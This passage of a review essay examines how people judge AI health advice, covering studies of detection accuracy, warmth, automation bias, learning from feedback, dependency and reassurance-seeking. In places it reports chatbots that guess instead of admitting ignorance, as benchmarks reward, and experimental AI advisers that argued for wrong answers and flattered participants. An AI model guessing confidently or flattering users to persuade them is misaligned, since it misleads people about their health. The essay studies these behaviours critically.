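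The paper's title overstates these results. An answer could count as low-accuracy because most of the physicians had marked it "maybe", so many of these answers were probably not plainly wrong. The physicians also knew they were rating an AI. Six others, who rated the same material without knowing who wrote what, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. The doctors' answers were short forum replies, some with typing errors and unexplained abbreviations, so comparing them with the AI's shows little about whether people prefer AI to proper medical care. The small gap between 95% and 87% is more informative, because the public barely noticed a difference that the first group of physicians had marked clearly.

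People did better in a more recent survey. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) surveyed 115 people in August 2025, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. They read 15 short chatbot conversations, each about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn or a child with a high fever. Each complaint appeared three times, twice with advice that Denecke and Gabarron considered accurate and once with advice they considered inaccurate. The replies also differed in tone and whether they included a disclaimer.

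Across all conversations, participants rated accurate advice as accurate 75% of the time and inaccurate advice as accurate 23% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. They also rated their trust in inaccurate advice two points lower on a seven-point scale. Age, gender, self-rated health literacy and earlier use of chatbots were not significantly associated with trust, but Denecke and Gabarron did not test whether any of these made people better at telling accurate advice from inaccurate advice.

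Some errors were much easier to spot than others. Only 11% of participants accepted a reply that told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", but 36% accepted one that attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water. The second reply is more like the mistakes newer chatbots make, which tend to be plausible and incomplete rather than absurd.

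The design probably made the task easier than it would be at home. Participants saw the conversations in a fixed order, and the numbering suggests that each wrong reply came just after a right one about the same complaint. Someone who had just read that chest pain could be a heart attack would be quick to doubt a reply that played it down. Participants also had to say whether the advice was accurate, a question few people ask themselves when looking up a symptom at home. No clinician checked which replies were accurate. The d′ of 1.4 is therefore better read as a measure of how well people judge answers when the errors are obvious and they have a correct answer for comparison. The MIT figure of 0.5 may be closer to ordinary use.

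### The cues people use instead of accuracy

People who can't judge the medical content have to judge how it is presented. This works fairly well with doctors, because one who explains something clearly and without hesitation has usually dealt with it before, but it works badly with a language model, which writes just as clearly when it is wrong.

*Fluency* is probably the most important of these cues. Participants in the MIT study rated how well they understood each answer on a five-point scale. The AI's answers scored about 4.5 and the doctors' 4.0. The low-accuracy AI answers were almost as easy to understand as the high-accuracy ones, so participants couldn't use clarity to tell them apart. *Length* can't explain the preference for AI answers in that study, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. Current chatbots often write several hundred words, and this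 thoroughness may earn them more trust, but Shekar and colleagues could not test this.

In the survey by Denecke and Gabarron, firm or tentative wording made little difference to how confident participants thought the chatbot sounded. On a seven-point scale, accurate replies averaged 5.4 when worded firmly and 5.3 when worded tentatively, while inaccurate replies averaged 4.0 and 4.1. People seem to have rated the chatbot as less confident when they doubted its advice, and to have paid little attention to the wording. However, the survey was a weak test of tone. An AI tool wrote the conversations, Denecke and Gabarron did not check that the tones differed, and one "tentative" reply began "It's probably just eye strain", which many readers would take as reassurance.

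Disclaimers showed no consistent effect either. Among replies with a disclaimer, the share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89%, depending on the scenario. It was 88% for two replies without a disclaimer, both of which gave bad advice. Because the disclaimers differed in wording and accompanied different advice, the survey cannot isolate their effect.

A reply can also seem trustworthy because it contains personal detail. A chatbot connected to someone's medical records can mention her last blood test and name the tablets she takes, which suggests that it has considered her case. It may have, and such details can improve the advice, but a model can also repeat a test result correctly and draw the wrong conclusion from it. None of the experiments described here varied personal detail, so its effect on trust is a plausible guess.

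The evidence on *warmth* is better, though it doesn't come from health questions. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six difficult general-knowledge questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, with a chatbot's suggested answer beside each one. The suggestions were right for about half the questions and wrong for the rest, in random order. Half the participants saw neutrally worded answers, and the other half saw the same answers rewritten to begin "Amazing question!", with emojis and a friendly offer to explore the topic further.

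Participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version of the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth encourages overreliance, and they emphasise that only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining their decisions. But the warm version raised agreement with right answers by nearly as much. That increase narrowly missed statistical significance, as did the overall effect on agreement. The simplest interpretation is that warmth makes people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Warmth would then do little harm in a chatbot that is nearly always right, but more in one that is often wrong.

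The experiment also did not show that warmth lowered people's scores. Each question had four options, so some people the warm chatbot persuaded might otherwise have picked a different wrong answer. Someone deciding whether to go to hospital may pay less attention to emojis than someone answering a quiz question about plants.

### Who checks the answer?

A person who can't tell whether an answer is right can still look it up. Yazan and colleagues put a web search button next to each question and allowed participants to use any other source. They also used a browser extension to record which pages participants opened, a more reliable method than asking them afterwards.

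Most participants either checked the chatbot's answers on every question or never did. Of the participants, 82 visited at least one ordinary web page for each of the six questions, 63 visited none, and 54 did so for only some questions. Neither the correctness of the chatbot's answer nor the chatbot's warmth had a detectable effect on whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look at other sources, but the researchers measured trust after the quiz, so the answers people had just seen may have affected it.

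So people chose poorly which answers to check. Ideally, someone with limited time would check the answers most likely to be wrong, or those where a mistake would do serious harm. Some participants tried to check the likely errors, since they were more likely to consult ordinary web pages when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. But this hunch was not very accurate, and it led them to reject many right answers as well as wrong ones.

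Looking at more web pages did not make participants more accurate either. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people started from the chatbot's answer and stopped at the first page that agreed with it. The researchers also deliberately picked questions on which popular web pages are misleading, which may help explain the result. By contrast, a person with a health question can usually find a reliable page from a hospital or a public health service. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools scored higher, but they may have been more careful or skilled to begin with. A second chatbot may also repeat the first one's errors if both were trained on the same mistaken sources.

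There is less evidence on how often people check health advice in daily life. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people from several countries in May 2024. Only 63 of them had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 12 (19%) said they had cross-checked its answers, and 30 (48%) said they had followed its advice. Among search engine users, about half had cross-checked the results, and 63% had followed the advice they found.

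There were so few chatbot users that the true rate of cross-checking could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 30%, and even that range assumes a representative sample, which this was not. The low rate also may not mean that chatbot users were careless. They were less likely to follow the advice, and people don't need to check advice they plan to ignore. Comparing sources is also a more natural part of using a search engine, which returns a page of links, than of using a chatbot, which gives a single answer that has to be checked elsewhere. When Yun and Bickmore asked how people had checked, the chatbot users named web searches, medical websites, books, papers and a podcast. None named a health professional, the most common choice among people who checked search engine results.

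Some people now use chatbots to check other sources. Alzghaibi (2026), in *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*, surveyed 475 people with diabetes or high blood pressure, recruited through patient groups on WhatsApp and Facebook. About 55% agreed that they use a chatbot to verify health information they come across online. In Yun and Bickmore's survey two years earlier, hardly anyone had used AI tools this way, but the two samples are too different to show a trend. The habit is appealing because a chatbot is likely to be more reliable than a rumour in a group chat, but people who rely on a chatbot to check facts may see no need to verify its own answers.

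### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the situation calls for. Checking takes effort, and when the machine is usually right, most checks find no errors. The bias can lead people to act on wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the output omits it. Overlooked problems are a particular worry in health, where many of the worst errors in AI advice are omissions.

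Accepting a wrong answer from an AI doesn't by itself demonstrate automation bias, because people might have believed the same words from a doctor or a leaflet. Denecke and Gabarron suggest that automation bias may be one reason some of their participants believed inaccurate advice, but they acknowledge that they had no comparison with advice from a clinician. Comparing people who have an AI with people who don't gives better evidence. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment of this kind by Kim and colleagues, in which people answered medical questions and could consult other sources. Those with access to an AI checked less and got fewer answers right than those without it. Looking things up on the web improved the AI group's accuracy, but it remained below that of the group without AI.

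Other research finds the opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Denecke and Gabarron note that people tend to rely too much on algorithms when a task seems objective or unfamiliar, but can quickly lose trust once they notice a mistake. *Resistance to medical AI* is the more specific tendency to prefer a human doctor even when the advice is the same.

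A third experiment by Shekar and colleagues shows some of this resistance. They told 100 people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, with the label chosen at random. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when the label said "doctor" than with either of the other labels. But the labels made little difference to most other ratings, and the "doctor" label did not make people trust low-accuracy AI answers more.

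The physicians in the study may have reacted more strongly. The three who knew which answers came from the AI rated them as less accurate, weaker and less complete than the doctors' answers. The six who did not know gave the AI's and the doctors' answers ratings that did not differ significantly on any of these measures. With so few physicians, and different ones in each group, this is only a hint that medical training does not stop people from judging an answer by its source.

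These findings are compatible because the studies put people in different situations. People tend to resist AI advice when a researcher draws attention to its source and they can imagine a doctor giving the advice instead. They tend to show automation bias when the answer is already on the screen and checking it would take work. Someone at home with a worrying symptom and no appointment is usually in the second situation. This may be why few people tell pollsters that they strongly trust AI health advice, while more have skipped a medical visit because of it. People also become averse to the advice only after seeing it make a mistake, and mistakes in health advice often stay hidden.

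Automation bias raises both H and F, and aversion lowers both. Neither makes a person better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Trust followed this pattern in the quiz by Yazan and colleagues, where participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. The same was true of participants who felt familiar with the topic, which suggests that a little knowledge may not protect people. The only trait that came close to indicating an ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was familiarity with AI and how chatbots work. Participants who rated themselves higher on it did better when the chatbot was wrong and not clearly worse when it was right.

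### Why a chatbot's confidence is a poor guide

People could rely on a chatbot more safely if it told them when it didn't have the answer. Some models do this much more often than others. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions on more than 40 topics. For the questions a model didn't answer correctly, the firm calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. It calls this the "hallucination rate", though "guessing rate" describes it better.

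In November 2026, OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, had guessing rates of 59% and 55% at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most computation before a reply (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Two Google models released in October had much lower rates, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for the more capable Gemini 4 Carbon (Huxiu, *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？*, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 22% to 94% for 26 leading models on a test of accuracy.

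The guessing rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong instead of declining, out of those it doesn't answer correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each have the right answer to 60 of 100 hard questions, a number chosen for illustration. The first guesses on 59% of the other 40, so it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times. About 28% of its 84 answers are wrong. The second guesses on only 4% of the 40, so it gives fewer than two wrong answers, or about 3% of its total. The second model's answers therefore deserve far more trust, even though both models have the same knowledge.

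A model that often guesses when it doesn't know the answer may still give few wrong answers in total if its knowledge is broad, because it has fewer gaps to fill. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered more of the test questions correctly than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The questions are also hard tests of recall on many subjects, whereas most health questions people ask are common ones that leading models answer well. The guessing rate matters more for rare conditions, unusual combinations of medicines and exact doses, where a model is more likely to lack the answer and the user is least able to notice a mistake.

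Models guess partly because of how developers score them. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, argues that most benchmarks reward guessing over declining to answer, and that this reinforces overconfidence during training. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right still earns a quarter of a point on average. If the test also takes away a point for each wrong answer, a guess raises the score on average only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

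The rate at which models guess can fall quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, its successor at the top of the range. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from the test in October, so the later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that OpenAI's models have become worse.

Even a model that rarely guesses has to express doubt in a way people notice. Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey rated tentative replies as sounding just as confident as firm ones. If they are typical, people will not notice a "probably" in the middle of a sentence. A plain statement that the chatbot does not have the answer is much harder to miss, but models with high guessing rates are the least likely to give one.

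## Does repeated use teach people when to trust the advice?

People who can't judge whether a particular answer is right might still learn, over many answers, how far to trust a chatbot. Most people come to trust weather forecasts this way without understanding the weather, because they can see the next day whether the forecast was right. This kind of learning requires feedback on whether the advice was correct.

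### Four experiments with good and bad advisers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much feedback matters. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother, for its size, than the Earth. The researchers picked questions that people often get wrong, and students in the first experiment scored 49%, no better than guessing.

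Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message and could change their answers. The adviser was usually a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, a *helpful* adviser always argued for the right answer, a *mixed* adviser did so half the time, and an *unhelpful* adviser never did. On the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants switched their answer to this fifth question.

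| Experiment | Participants | Feedback after each question? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversations | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and they relied less on advisers that had misled them. In the second, participants saw no correct answers, and an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded as many people as one that had been right four times. The final question in both experiments was one the participant felt unsure about. Many would have switched answers anyway, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have done so in the first experiment.

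The third experiment was a harder test. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and the final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. On that question, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, 67% of participants with a helpful adviser gave up their correct answer, compared with 21% of those with an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference well within what chance would produce, so participants showed no sign of having learned which kind of adviser they had.

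Jones and colleagues had expected people to learn something even without feedback, because people had done so in earlier experiments with numerical advice. If an adviser dates the American constitution to 1450, anyone who roughly knows the period can tell that he doesn't know the answer. But a language model can surround an equally bad answer with a fluent argument, which may make the error harder to notice.

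Participants noticed some of the errors. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, those without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers that the adviser pressed on them and 48% of the false ones. But they treated each false answer as a separate disagreement and did not become warier of the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

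Even people who had concluded that the adviser was unreliable sometimes followed its advice. Participants in the first experiment rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still switched to its answer on the final question. People can therefore rely on advice they have little trust in, at least when they have no firm view of their own.

Participants in the experiments also seemed to trust the AI adviser from the start, rather than starting out cautious and learning to trust it. In the fourth experiment, 83% of participants whose adviser disagreed with them on the first question switched to its answer. That rate rose only slightly when the adviser was always right, but fell to 55% by the last question when participants saw it get some answers wrong.

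### Human advisers, flattery and careful thinking

In the fourth experiment, some participants had a human adviser, and they did not know whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Over all five questions, including those where the adviser agreed from the start, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's answer 65% of the time. A good record also helped the AI much more than it helped the humans.

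These human advisers were other participants, not experts, and the researchers had told them to argue for an assigned answer. In about half the conversations, they had originally chosen the opposite answer. Their messages were a quarter as long as the AI's, and they often defended true answers with false reasons, such as the claim that Everest is less than a mile tall. The comparison shows that a language model argues better than an untrained stranger, but it is little evidence of how patients would weigh a chatbot against a doctor.

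Jones and colleagues also had a language model label the tactics in more than 3,500 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most clearly linked to a switch. When the AI's first message flattered the participant, the odds of a switch were about 2.5 times as high, after allowing for how the participant had opened the conversation. This does not prove that flattery changed anyone's mind, because the researchers did not assign it at random and the AI may have flattered people who already seemed open to its view.

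People who scored higher on *need for cognition*, a liking for effortful thinking, were somewhat harder to persuade. For each standard deviation increase in score, they switched answers about four percentage points less often. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no more resistant, although they had answered more questions correctly at the start. This fits the other results, since a participant who follows the argument closely has a chance of finding the flaw, while one who only knows the subject may recognise the terms and check less carefully.

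### How far the puzzles apply to health

Some differences between these puzzles and health questions suggest that people would learn better at home. Participants earned nothing for accuracy, and wrong answers about billiard balls had no consequences. Someone with a bad headache has more reason to think hard, and can ask another person or look the symptom up. The learning phase also consisted of only four short conversations in one sitting. Participants in the no-feedback experiments were all students at one American university, most of them about 21.

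The main difference, however, suggests that real chatbots are harder to judge. The unhelpful adviser was wrong every time, which no real chatbot is. If people cannot tell an adviser that is always wrong from one that is always right, they have little chance of noticing that a chatbot is right 90% of the time rather than 95%. Even with perfect feedback, noticing this would take a while. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of answering ten questions without an error, compared with 60% for one that is right 95% of the time, so ten correct answers in a row would not be unusual for either.

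The closest health experiment used an image classifier, not a chatbot. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's verdicts on 15 skin marks, some of them melanomas. Each verdict came with a melanoma score, a reliability score, and a map of the parts of the picture that had mattered most. Participants rated their trust in each verdict but never learned which were correct.

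Participants' ratings averaged about 70 out of 100, and Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that trust matched accuracy better as participants gained experience. This agrees with the puzzle experiments but supports them only weakly. The statistical model that would have tracked the match from case to case did not give reliable estimates, so the researchers could only examine how trust itself changed. Participants also had very little experience with the advice, since they saw only fifteen cases in half an hour.

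### Why recovery is misleading feedback

At home, people see what happens after they take the advice, but minor illnesses usually clear up whether the advice was good or bad, and serious errors tend to show up late. Jones and colleagues mention that feedback on dietary advice, for example, may arrive too late to learn from. They add that real outcomes have many other causes, so it is hard to trace a failure to the adviser.

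People also rarely learn what would have happened if they had done something else. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to go to hospital, and the doctors find nothing wrong. He may decide that the chatbot is too cautious. But chest pain can justify an urgent check even when most checks find nothing, so the advice may have been right. If he had stayed at home and felt better, he would have concluded that staying there was right, even if he had only been lucky.

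Users do get usable feedback on some health questions. A person with diabetes who asks how a meal will affect her blood sugar can measure it two hours later. A pharmacist can correct a wrong dose the same day. Most people in KFF's survey who had asked AI about physical health also followed up with a professional, who may have told them if the chatbot was wrong. But people miss this correction if the chatbot wrongly persuades them that they don't need to see a professional, which is its most dangerous mistake.

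### Ten complaints that would have cleared up anyway

A hypothetical example shows how someone could come to trust a chatbot that hasn't earned it. Over two years, a woman asks a chatbot about ten health complaints, all of which would have cleared up whatever she did. Half the advice is poor. Current chatbots are normally much better than this, but the exaggeration makes the effect easier to see. She follows all the advice and recovers every time.

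Before the first question, she thinks the chatbot is as likely to be right as wrong. She then counts each recovery as a correct answer. The rule of succession, a standard formula for this kind of learning, gives her estimate of the chance that the next answer will be right as (recoveries + 1) ÷ (complaints + 2).

| Complaint | The chatbot's advice | Sound? | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
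| Cold | Rest and drink plenty | Yes | 67% |
| Sore throat | Take some leftover antibiotics | No | 75% |
| Mild ankle sprain | Rest it, then start moving it again | Yes | 80% |
| Stomach bug | Drink nothing until it stops | No | 83% |
| Headache after a day at a screen | Take a break and a painkiller | Yes | 86% |
| Strained back | Stay in bed for a week | No | 88% |
| Itchy rash from a new soap | Stop using the soap | Yes | 89% |
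| Small burn | Hold ice against it | No | 90% |
| Cough after a cold | Wait, but see a doctor if it lasts over three weeks | Yes | 91% |
| Racing heart after strong coffee | It's only the coffee (with no question about fainting or chest pain) | No | 92% |

Her estimate has reached 92% instead of the true 50% because she counted recoveries as correct answers.

A recovery is evidence for the chatbot only if it is more likely after sound advice than after poor advice. Suppose that 99% of people with complaints like these recover quickly after sound advice and 97% after poor advice. Suppose too that her chatbot's advice is either always sound or always poor, and that she at first thinks the two equally likely. Each recovery should multiply the odds that the advice is sound by 0.99 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.02. After two years and ten recoveries, the odds are 1.23 to 1, so she should be about 55% sure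 that the advice is sound, up from 50% at the start.

Then, after a long flight, one of her calves swells and hurts. The chatbot suggests a pulled muscle, but it could be a blood clot. Two years ago she would probably have rung a doctor. If it turns out to be a pulled muscle, her estimate will rise again.

Nobody has shown that people's trust in health chatbots grows this way. In the puzzle experiments, reliance was high from the start and mostly stayed level when participants received no feedback. This woman, however, receives ten signals that look like success. When participants in the first experiment saw that a helpful adviser had been right, the share who accepted its answer when they disagreed with it rose from 80% on the first question to 95% on the fourth. If recovering from a sore throat feels like the same sort of confirmation, using a chatbot for health advice could leave people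 worse at judging when to trust it than an experiment with no feedback would.

### Dependent users and wrong health information

Pew's survey found that people who often get health information from chatbots rate it as more accurate than lighter users do. That would be harmless if regular users were also better at noticing when the information is wrong. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) looked at this in two experiments in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*. The first involved 338 American students, nearly all in business or economics, and the second involved 563 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

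Participants first answered questions about how much they habitually rely on generative AI, which gave each of them a five-point score for what the researchers call *learned dependency*. They then saw real hospital discharge instructions side by side with a version by GPT-4o. Participants were randomly assigned either a faithful version or one with changes to important medical details, in three places in the first experiment and six in the second. They then rated their trust on a five-point scale.

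In both experiments, people trusted the accurate version more than the altered one, but the difference was smaller among people with higher dependency scores. These people also trusted the AI's text more overall.

The size of this effect is easiest to see in the second experiment. Leaving out age, education and similar factors, the researchers' equation is:

trust = a constant + 0.203*A* + 0.822*D* − 0.459*AD*

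*A* is 1 for the accurate text and 0 for the altered one, and *D* is the person's dependency. Ahmed and colleagues subtracted the average dependency score from everyone's score before fitting the equation, so *D* = 0 for a person of average dependency. Accuracy raises that person's trust by 0.203 points, but it lowers trust by 0.256 points (0.203 − 0.459 = −0.256) for someone whose dependency is one point above average.

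| Dependency | Trust in the altered text | Trust in the accurate text | Effect of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point below average | −0.82 | −0.16 | +0.66 |
| Average | 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| One point above average | +0.82 | +0.57 | −0.26 |

(The two middle columns show the difference from an average person's trust in the altered text.)

On these figures, accuracy stops raising trust at about 0.44 points above the average, and people more dependent than that trust the wrong text slightly more. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the reversal, because even the most favourable plausible values the researchers give for both coefficients leave the effect just below zero, at −0.05. But the equation assumes a straight line, and the true relationship may bend near the top of the scale. There is no obvious reason why anyone would prefer altered instructions, so the safer reading is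 that accuracy made little or no difference to the most dependent people.

The same calculation does not work for the first experiment. Its accuracy coefficient is 2.107, an implausibly large effect for an average person on a scale from 1 to 5. The coefficient makes more sense if the researchers did not centre the dependency scores in that analysis. It would then describe the effect for someone with a dependency score of zero, which the scale does not allow.

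The trust questions in the second experiment also complicate the result. Two of the four measured agreement with "I trust AI tools" and "AI tools are trustworthy" rather than trust in the text. People who depend on AI will agree with these, so part of the link between dependency and trust comes from asking about much the same thing twice. Someone who tends to agree with any statement would also score high on both scales and seem indifferent to accuracy. Mechanical Turk participants earned 50 cents for a task that took the students about ten minutes, which gave them little reason to compare two medical texts line by line.

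The most important limitation is that the researchers assigned accuracy at random but only measured dependency. Habitual use may have made people less careful, but it is just as possible that people who dislike checking details both use AI more and miss more errors. Need for cognition, which was associated with resistance to persuasion in the puzzle experiments, could explain both. Ahmed and colleagues sometimes write as if dependency weakens judgement, but their experiments show only that the two are correlated. The link is worrying for chatbot designers either way, because the people who use a chatbot most are the least likely to notice its mistakes. In signal detection terms, they would have a lower d′ and also be more willing to accept answers.

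Ahmed and colleagues also tried to help people notice the errors by showing half the participants key parts of the AI's text in bold. In the second experiment, the bold type covered all six altered places. It had no detectable effect on trust in either experiment and did not make dependent people more sensitive to accuracy, perhaps because bold type usually marks what is important and readers had no hint that the words might be wrong. A label with instructions to compare a dose with the original could work better, but the researchers did not test one.

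### Does health judgement decline with use?

Regular users may also lose the ability to manage alone. *Cognitive offloading* means using an aid, such as a shopping list or satellite navigation, to reduce mental work. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* distinguishes chatbots from older tools by what they take over. A search engine saves people from having to remember things and a calculator saves them from doing arithmetic, while a chatbot can also reason and weigh options for them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor about a rash relies on it for judgement as well as facts.

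Offloading work to a tool is often sensible. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A chatbot could similarly improve a parent's skills if it explained which signs are dangerous when a child has a fever and the parent remembered them next time.

There is good evidence that AI can hinder learning. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those who could freely use a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on an exam taken without the tutor. In a smaller trial, 52 software developers learned a new programming library. Those who had AI help scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others. *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language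 Models Versus Web Search*, which covers seven experiments and 10,462 participants, found that people risk gaining shallower knowledge from an AI's summary than from searching the web themselves.

None of this evidence shows a decline in skill. The students and developers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they had. Surveys that link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking cannot show a decline either, because they examine people at a single moment, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out. A drop in performance when the AI is taken away may only mean that people are missing a useful tool, not that using it harmed them, a distinction that *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) emphasises.

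The closest test of whether repeated use weakens judgement concerns news. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct verdict, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. When they judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

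The judgements people made at the start of each session are a better test of whether they lost skill, because they had not used the chatbot for two weeks. These fell by only 6.8 points, which could easily be chance. The larger drop may reflect tiredness, or a habit of relying on the chatbot that wears off between sessions, rather than lost skill. The study also had no comparison group without AI, so people might have got worse at judging the later items anyway. The evidence is firmer that a month of correct explanations did not make people any better on their own, though 18 of the 67 participants went from being sceptical to believing that the AI had taught them something.

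Rani and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who became worse at detecting cancer unaided after working with AI during colonoscopies. Those doctors could lose a trained skill that they had practised on every patient, but most members of the public have no comparable skill. In the Oxford trial, people without a chatbot also tended to underestimate how urgent a problem was, so the judgement that chatbots might erode was not very good to begin with.

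Studies of cognitive offloading have rarely included members of the public. *Cognitive Task Substitution, Cognitive Offloading, and Behavioral Dependency on Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Technologies*, a review of the field, lists mainly students, teachers, clinicians and other professionals among the people studied. None of the experiments described here measured whether members of the public become worse at judging symptoms after months of asking a chatbot about them.

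If relying on a chatbot weakens people's ability to judge symptoms, the effect may be easier to find in people who never learned to do so than in people who have forgotten how. A parent who has nursed a first child through several fevers usually knows by the second child what a harmless fever looks like and when something is different. A parent who asked a chatbot every few hours may have handled each fever just as safely but still not know what to look for. Researchers could test this by giving some new parents a chatbot and others an ordinary leaflet, then asking both groups a year later to assess a set of feverish children without help.

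## Why do some people keep going back for reassurance?

A person can judge an answer correctly and still ask the same question again. Suppose a woman finds a small lump in her neck after a cold, and a chatbot tells her it is probably a swollen gland. She believes this, but twenty minutes later she wants to read it again. She is *seeking reassurance*, which means trying to relieve anxiety by repeatedly asking for confirmation that nothing is wrong. Better calibration would do little for her, because she isn't trying to find out anything new.

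Psychologists knew about repeated reassurance-seeking long before chatbots existed, mainly from health anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Health anxiety is excessive worry about having or developing a serious illness. OCD involves intrusive thoughts and repetitive behaviour. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* estimates that 1% to 3% of people have OCD at some point in their lives. Other people return to a chatbot out of habit or attachment, and many just have a new question.

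### How one question leads to another

The woman's evening might go like this (the anxiety ratings are invented):

| Time | What happens | Anxiety (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | She feels a lump in her neck. | 3 |
| 9:02 | She thinks it could be lymphoma, a cancer of the lymph system. | 8 |
| 9:04 | She asks the chatbot and reads that glands often swell after a cold and usually shrink again. | 3 |
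| 9:20 | She remembers the word "usually" and presses the lump. | 7 |
| 9:22 | She asks whether a cancerous lump would hurt, and reads that a painful one more often means infection. | 4 |
| 9:45 | She can't tell whether hers hurts, or is only sore from the pressing. | 8 |

The cycle starts when a person notices a sensation and thinks of a frightening explanation for it. Asking for reassurance brings relief, but the relief fades, and a detail of the last answer becomes the next doubt. *Illness anxiety disorder* describes two interview studies that found a similar pattern. Halldorsson and Salkovskis found that people with health anxiety often sought reassurance because they had intrusive thoughts about health, misread bodily symptoms and feared that something would go wrong. Okita and colleagues interviewed ten people with hypochondriasis, an older diagnosis for severe health anxiety. They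 found that people sought medical care to gain certainty, for example by seeing another doctor when symptoms persisted after earlier doctors' reassurance.

Two processes keep the cycle going. The first is *negative reinforcement*, in which an act becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant. Asking the question at 9:04 cut the woman's anxiety from 8 to 3 within two minutes, so she is more likely to ask again the next time she feels anxious. This can happen even if the answer is wrong or uninformative.

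In the other process, reassurance keeps her from learning that her anxiety might have fallen by itself if she had waited. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain why this matters by describing exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD. Patients face whatever triggers the fear and hold back from the act that normally relieves it. The catastrophe they expect does not come, and they discover that they can bear not knowing. On the current theory, the old fear stays in memory, but a new memory of safety competes with it. Reassurance that comes too early ends the uncertainty before patients have tested their prediction.

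*Intolerance of uncertainty*, a difficulty in bearing even a small chance that something is wrong, explains why good answers don't satisfy some people. Suppose the woman first puts the chance of cancer at 10%, and each answer cuts the odds tenfold. Her estimate falls to 1.1%, then 0.11%, then 0.011%. Most people would stop after the first answer, but no number of answers will satisfy someone who needs the risk to be zero. In practice, her estimate should hardly move after the first answer, because asking the same chatbot again about the same lump adds almost no evidence.

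### Cyberchondria

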